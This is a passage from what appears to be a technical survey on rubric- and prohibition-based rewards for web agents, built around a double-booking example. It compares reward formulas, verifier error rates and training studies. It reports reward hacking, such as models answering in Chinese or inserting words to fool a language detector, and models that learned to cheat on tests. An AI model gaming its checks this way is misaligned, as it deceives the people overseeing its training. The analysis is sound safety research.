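| Clean booking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicate booking | 1 | 5/6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right booking, changed card | 1 | 5/6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Clean booking, with a check on the bank's site | 1 | 5/6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues turn RubricArmor's lists into rewards by averaging. This works reasonably well for text answers, where an empty answer satisfies almost nothing. But an agent that never opens the browser obeys every prohibition, so with three task items and the seven prohibitions from the flight list, it would score 7 out of 10.

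Averaging also makes each violation lower the reward by less as the list grows. Failing one of n equally weighted items lowers the reward by 1/n, so a run that fails only one of five or more items still reaches the 0.8 threshold that Awadallah and colleagues used to select training data. The double-booking run in the table passes at 0.83. A developer can fix this by giving the prohibition more points, but the agent that does nothing also earns those points.

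Gating removes both problems, but it penalizes the harmless visit to the bank's site as severely as booking a second ticket. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a study of agents that learn to follow norms, points out that multiplying by zero also can't penalize two violations more than one. An agent that has already booked twice therefore loses nothing more by overwriting the card.

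Penalized success does count each violation. The same study advises against it when the task reward has no upper limit, because the agent may find a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking a norm. The flight reward can't exceed 1, so any λ above 1 makes a violation score lower than not booking. The phantom item then becomes a serious problem, because an agent that reaches the bank's security check would score higher by abandoning the purchase.

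The study proposes tracking expected reward and expected violations separately. The agent first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the most rewarding of those. This is appealing if the list of prohibitions is perfect, but if it includes the phantom prohibition, the agent would never pay on a site that uses the bank's check.

### Comparing runs with each other

Many training methods adjust the agent according to how each run compares with other attempts at the same task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the usual formula, which comes from a method called GRPO:

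advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes a run's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table gives the advantage of one double-booking run in two groups of eight, calculated from the rewards above.

| Reward | Seven clean runs, one duplicate | Four clean runs, one duplicate, three that do nothing |
|---|---|---|
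| Success only | 0 | +0.77 |
| Average | −2.65 | +0.18 |
| Gated | −2.65 | −1.00 |
| Penalized (λ = 0.3) | −2.65 | +0.24 |

In the first group, all three formulas that include the prohibitions discourage the duplicate equally, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. In the second group, averaging and the small penalty both reinforce the double booking, because its reward is still above the group's average. A penalty above about 0.43 would reverse this. In some variants of the method, which leave out the division, the size of the penalty matters in both groups.

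So a prohibition can lower a run's score without discouraging the behavior, especially early in training, when many runs don't get the ticket.

### Scoring one action at a time

Web-Shepherd also averages over checklist items, but for one proposed action at a time. Kim and colleagues calculate the average from the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" and "In Progress":

score = (1/L) × the sum over all L items of [P("Yes") + 0.5 × P("In Progress")]

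If the model gives an item a 30% chance of "Yes" and a 40% chance of "In Progress", the item contributes 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. The system can average several such judgments of the same action.

Kim and colleagues defend step-by-step scoring with an example similar to the double booking. A model can write several solutions to a math problem and submit the best one, but an agent that makes eight attempts at booking a plane ticket can't get refunds for the other seven. Scoring the second click on "pay" before it happens could stop the user from paying for a second ticket, while a reward calculated after the run would come too late to prevent it.

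The formula suits prohibitions no better than the checklist format does. If the agent has typed a new card number but not yet saved it, giving half marks for "In Progress" seems wrong. The points an agent gets just for obeying a prohibition do less harm here than in a reward for the whole run, because when the system compares several possible next actions, each one starts with the same points and the ranking doesn't change.

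### The Universal Verifier's two scores

The Universal Verifier keeps its process score and outcome separate. The process score is the share of applicable rubric points that the agent earned. The outcome is a verdict on whether the agent met the user's goal, recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. When a developer runs several copies of the scoring steps to reduce noise, the system takes the median process score and a majority vote on the outcome.

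A double booking would nearly always make the outcome 0 but would only partly lower the process score. An agent stopped by a login wall can still earn full process credit, but its outcome is 0 because the user got nothing. Rosset and colleagues deduct process points for giving up after a single failed attempt, so the score doesn't simply reward stopping.

The two scores can influence each other. The automated research agent that revised the verifier's prompts got its largest improvement by adding the rubric score to the outcome prompt. If the rubric score is 95% or more, the judge must name a specific critical problem before it can fail the run. This rule seems sensible for trivial complaints. But if the rubric has no prohibition against double booking and the side-effect search misses the second payment, the perfect rubric score makes it harder for the outcome check to correct the mistake.

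### How accurate the verifier is

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, neither of which uses a rubric. They used two datasets. The first has 140 runs labeled by in-house experts, and the second has 106 runs labeled by Browserbase's annotators. The table covers only whether the agent achieved the user's goal. FP is the share of bad runs that the judge passed, FN is the share of good runs that it failed, and κ is agreement corrected for chance.

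| Judge and model | In-house: FP | FN | κ | Browserbase: FP | FN | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

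The Universal Verifier passes very few bad runs, but it fails almost a third of the good ones. This is reasonable when selecting runs to imitate, because the developer can usually collect more, but less so when measuring how good an agent is.

After being upgraded to GPT-5.2, the older judges passed far fewer bad runs but failed more good ones, and WebJudge's overall agreement on the in-house runs fell. Rosset and colleagues call the newer model's benefit modest and conclude that their verifier's advantage comes mainly from its design. The table supports that conclusion, although WebVoyager's κ on the Browserbase runs nearly tripled with the upgrade.

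The results on both datasets probably overstate how well the Universal Verifier agrees with people. Its developers measured successive versions against the in-house labels, so they could tune the design to that set. Annotators gave the Browserbase labels in the table after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Against the labels they gave beforehand, κ was 0.39 and the verifier failed 62% of the runs that people had passed. It passed only 5% of the runs they had failed, so the choice of labels affects the false positive rate much less than the overall agreement. Rosset and colleagues don't report the older judges' results against those earlier labels.

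These figures are very weak evidence about side effects, which were probably very rare in both datasets. Rosset and colleagues also did not test the verifier without its side-effect search, or compare its results with and without prohibitions in the rubric. Their ablations, which measured the effect of changing one part of the system, varied only the models.

One of those ablations separates the effect of the rubric from that of the judge. Six other models first scored runs with their own rubrics, then with rubrics from GPT-5.2. The share of bad runs with a passing process score fell for all six, from 26% to 9% for GPT-5.4 and from 24% to 21% for o4-mini. For some models, the outcome verdict was less sensitive to the change in rubrics. GPT-4o passed 36% of the bad runs with its own rubrics and 34% with GPT-5.2's. A good rubric can reduce false positives, but most of the benefit may be lost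 if the judge is weak.

### When a list reduces the number of errors

How good a list of prohibitions must be depends on how often side effects happen. Success-only judging passes every run that reached the goal, so if a share p of those runs had a side effect, its error rate on them is p.

Now add a list that catches a share r of the side-effect runs and wrongly fails a share f of the clean ones. The error rate becomes

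p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

which is lower than p when

p × r > (1 − p) × f

or equivalently when f is below p × r / (1 − p).

The value of r depends on both the list and the judge. If the list covers 70% of the side effects that agents actually cause, and the judge detects 70% of those, r is about 0.5. Phantom criteria and false positives from the judge both raise f.

Suppose r is 0.5 and agents cause side effects in 4.1% of runs, the office benchmark's rate for clear requests. Out of 1,000 runs that reach the goal, 41 have a side effect, and the list catches about 20 of them. The list reduces total errors only if it fails fewer than about 20 of the 959 clean runs, or 2.1%. If it fails 5% of them, it adds about 48 errors and removes about 20.

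The next table gives the highest acceptable f at three rates: the office benchmark's rate for all successful runs, its rate for clear requests, and an assumed 1% for calmer conditions. The last column assumes that passing a bad run does ten times as much harm as failing a good one.

| Share of runs with a side effect | Highest f, equal costs | Highest f, ten-to-one costs |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 7.3% | 73% |
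| 4.1% | 2.1% | 21% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |

The equal-cost limits are hard to meet with a long list of prohibitions. If each of eight prohibitions wrongly fails 1% of clean runs, and these mistakes are independent, the list wrongly fails 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, of clean runs, which is above all three limits. In practice the mistakes probably overlap somewhat, because one confusing page can trigger several prohibitions. But even if they overlapped completely, f would be 1%, which is still too high when only one run in a hundred has a side effect.

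A developer can also apply the test to a single prohibition. Adding it reduces the number of errors if, among the runs that the rest of the list would pass, it rejects more bad runs than good ones. "No more than one new booking" can meet this standard even if agents seldom book twice, because a good run almost never breaks it. A ban on joining the frequent-flyer program could easily fall short.

### When one mistake costs more

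If passing a bad run costs a and failing a good one costs b, the list pays for itself when

p × r × a > (1 − p) × f × b

If side effects occur in 4.1% of runs, the eight-item list, with its 7.7% false-alarm rate, breaks even when missing a side effect is about 3.6 times as bad as raising a false alarm. The break-even ratio rises to about 15 if side effects occur in 1% of runs.

For a public ranking of agents, it may be fair to weight wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected runs equally, since both distort the scores. For imitation, a wrongly accepted run is probably much worse than a wrongly rejected one, which only requires another attempt.

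Filtering with the list also lowers the proportion of bad examples in the training data under a much weaker condition. It only requires r to be greater than f, so that the list removes a larger share of the bad runs than of the good ones. With a 4.1% side-effect rate, r at 0.5 and f at 7.7%, the bad share of the accepted runs falls to 2.3%, and the developer discards about 9.5% of the goal-reaching runs. The same list would make an evaluation less accurate overall.

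Reinforcement learning has a similar condition, at least when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe how a verifier's errors shrink the difference in average reward between good and bad runs. With a perfect verifier the difference is 1, and with an imperfect one it is

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

Among runs that reach the goal, success-only judging passes every run with side effects and fails no clean run, so J is 1 − 1 − 0, or zero, and the reward contains no information about side effects. With the list, J becomes r − f, or about 0.42 in the same example. An agent can therefore learn something from an imperfect list even when the list increases the total number of wrong verdicts. But J is an incomplete guide because a generated list's errors are not random; for example, a list that omits double bookings misses them every time.

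### What verifier errors do to training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of repeated error by deliberately breaking a verifier. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added errors to the verifier, one type at a time.

| What the broken verifier did | Effect on the models' real accuracy |
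|---|---|
| Made random mistakes at a moderate rate | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejected correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejected correct answers in English | A longer delay |
| Accepted wrong answers close to the right one | Stopped improving early |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Stopped improving early |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

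The last two rows differ because each word came with different behavior. A model that began with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic properly, while one that tried to include "python" wrote code it couldn't run and then gave an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues found that false positives do the most damage when the rewarded behavior is common at the start of training and tends to occur with wrong answers.

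A missing prohibition most resembles the verifier that accepted near misses. By about the 50th training step, that verifier accepted almost every wrong answer, so nearly every attempt earned full reward and the models had little reason to become more exact. Similarly, an agent judged only on getting the right ticket might learn to book reliably, then stop improving and keep its habit of paying twice. Complete collapse seems less likely, because the agent must still book the right flight to earn the reward.

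A phantom prohibition causes false negatives, which mostly delayed learning in these experiments, but the models also learned unwanted workarounds. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. An agent that loses points for leaving the airline's website might similarly avoid fares that require bank verification, even when they are cheapest. If every payment requires verification, the agent cannot complete a booking without breaking the rubric item, however long it trains.

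Relying on an error rate measured before training is also risky. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the models ended up worse, apparently because the reward now pushed their answers consistently too high or too low. Similarly, a list of prohibitions that misses few side effects in runs before training could still miss one that training makes common.

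All of this evidence comes from arithmetic tasks, with errors chosen by the experimenters. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors that come with a programming test suite and stay attached to particular tasks, which is closer to AppWorld's failure to count payment requests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with leaky programming tests in which the training reward rose too high, but accuracy on other problems didn't change and false positives didn't grow over 800 training steps. Such errors therefore don't always spread, perhaps because the model can't easily learn what triggers them. By contrast, a model would easily learn to pay again when a page is slow.

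There is even less evidence from agents. Gupta and Joshi write that training studies of agentic verification do not yet exist. Abrich cites one that their survey seems to have missed, an anonymous conference submission. In that study, making half of the training verifiers too permissive reduced an agent's true capability by 7 points. The environments were synthetic, and the result isn't specifically about side effects.

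Imitation also has risks. In one study covered by the survey, researchers trained six models on examples from another model, 1.2% of which contained cheating on the tests. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Cheating on a test is a different fault from double booking, but 1.2% is well below the 2.3% of bad examples that would remain after filtering in the calculation above.

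### Agents that learn to avoid acting

Penalties can also teach an agent that doing nothing is safest. Suppose an inexperienced agent tries to book a ticket and succeeds cleanly with probability q. Otherwise, it overwrites the saved card, gets stuck, and never buys the ticket. Under averaging, the failed run satisfies two of the six items and earns 1/3, while doing nothing earns 1/2. Trying earns more on average than doing nothing only if q is above 1/4.

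With penalized success, the failed run earns −λ and doing nothing earns 0, so trying pays only when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

Trying is better than doing nothing only if the agent's success rate is above 23% for a penalty of 0.3, 50% for a penalty of 1, and 75% for a penalty of 3. Gated success never makes trying worse than doing nothing, because doing nothing earns zero and trying can't earn less. But if an untrained agent almost never completes a clean booking, nearly all its runs earn the same reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

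*Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover when tools fail, reports that without partial credit, 38% of its training tasks had no variation in reward. It gives an unfinished run up to 0.3 for required actions the agent got right. It also multiplies the reward by 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on repetition, and four or more identical calls reduce the reward to zero. An idle agent gets nothing because partial credit goes only to completed steps. A developer could do the same for bookings by giving partial credit for task items and none for obeying prohibitions.

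Sometimes doing nothing is correct, such as when a request needs no tool. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives full reward for making no calls only on those tasks, and on others it deducts points for calls beyond an allowance. A task that needs four calls has an allowance of six, so the formula wouldn't penalize an agent for paying twice. A general penalty for wasted effort is therefore a poor substitute for prohibiting a second booking.

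*RLVP* (2026) tests penalties more directly. Its method rewards the outcome and separately penalizes violations along the way. In synthetic tasks with precise rules, agents kept a high success rate and almost stopped breaking the rules. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the penalty cut harmful actions to roughly a sixth. The success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the noise.

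The synthetic results are encouraging because the agents still did the work. The TerminalBench result is harder to interpret because the small model rarely completed a task under either reward, so success rates don't show whether it became more careful or merely attempted less. A study of prohibitions should also report how often the agent acts at all and how often it finishes tasks that require an irreversible step.

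### Training on generated prohibitions

No published study appears to have trained a web agent on prohibitions that a model wrote from the user's instruction. Several studies have trained agents on similar rules that a program can check. *SENTINEL* (2026), unrelated to Wu and Gong's checker of the same name, rewards tool-using agents for reaching the right final data. It also checks whether they respected the task's constraints before changing anything, and penalizes repeated calls that make no progress.

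*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) subtracts a single penalty if a run's history contains any violation of the user's conditions. For example, a user may withdraw permission to use an outside service, then restore it for public data only. The same actions can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the permission, even though their result and task reward are the same. The permissions are part of the simulated environment, so the training program can detect violations reliably. A list of constraints generated for a live airline site would not be part of the environment, and the program could not reliably detect violations of it.

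Showing an agent its mistakes may not help much without reinforcement learning. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared imitation of only good examples with methods that also used bad examples labeled by a verifier. The bad examples brought no improvement in that setting. None of the trained models learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request was ambiguous.

The closest evidence on generated lists comes from text answers. Yang and colleagues found that training with RubricArmor usually gave better results than training with directly written rubrics. Gupta and Joshi's survey covers some less successful cases. Under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited rubric items that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but other judges, working without a rubric, still preferred the original model's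 answers on 78.4% of prompts, so improving the judge did not correct the rubric.

In another surveyed study, incomplete rubrics lowered quality only gradually, while reversed rubrics cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9. The reversed negative items in Qwen's health rubrics are therefore more worrying than the missing ones. A prohibition on double booking that mistakenly gives points for it would be far worse than no prohibition.

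Abrich proposes training one agent on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired tests, with the same amount of computing, and counting duplicate writes throughout training. This comparison could settle part of the question. A third agent could train on the original tests plus a generated list, and a fourth on the same tests and list with a few phantom prohibitions added. The third would show how much of the repair's benefit a generated list provides, and the fourth would show whether the agent learns to work around bad items or stops attempting the tasks.
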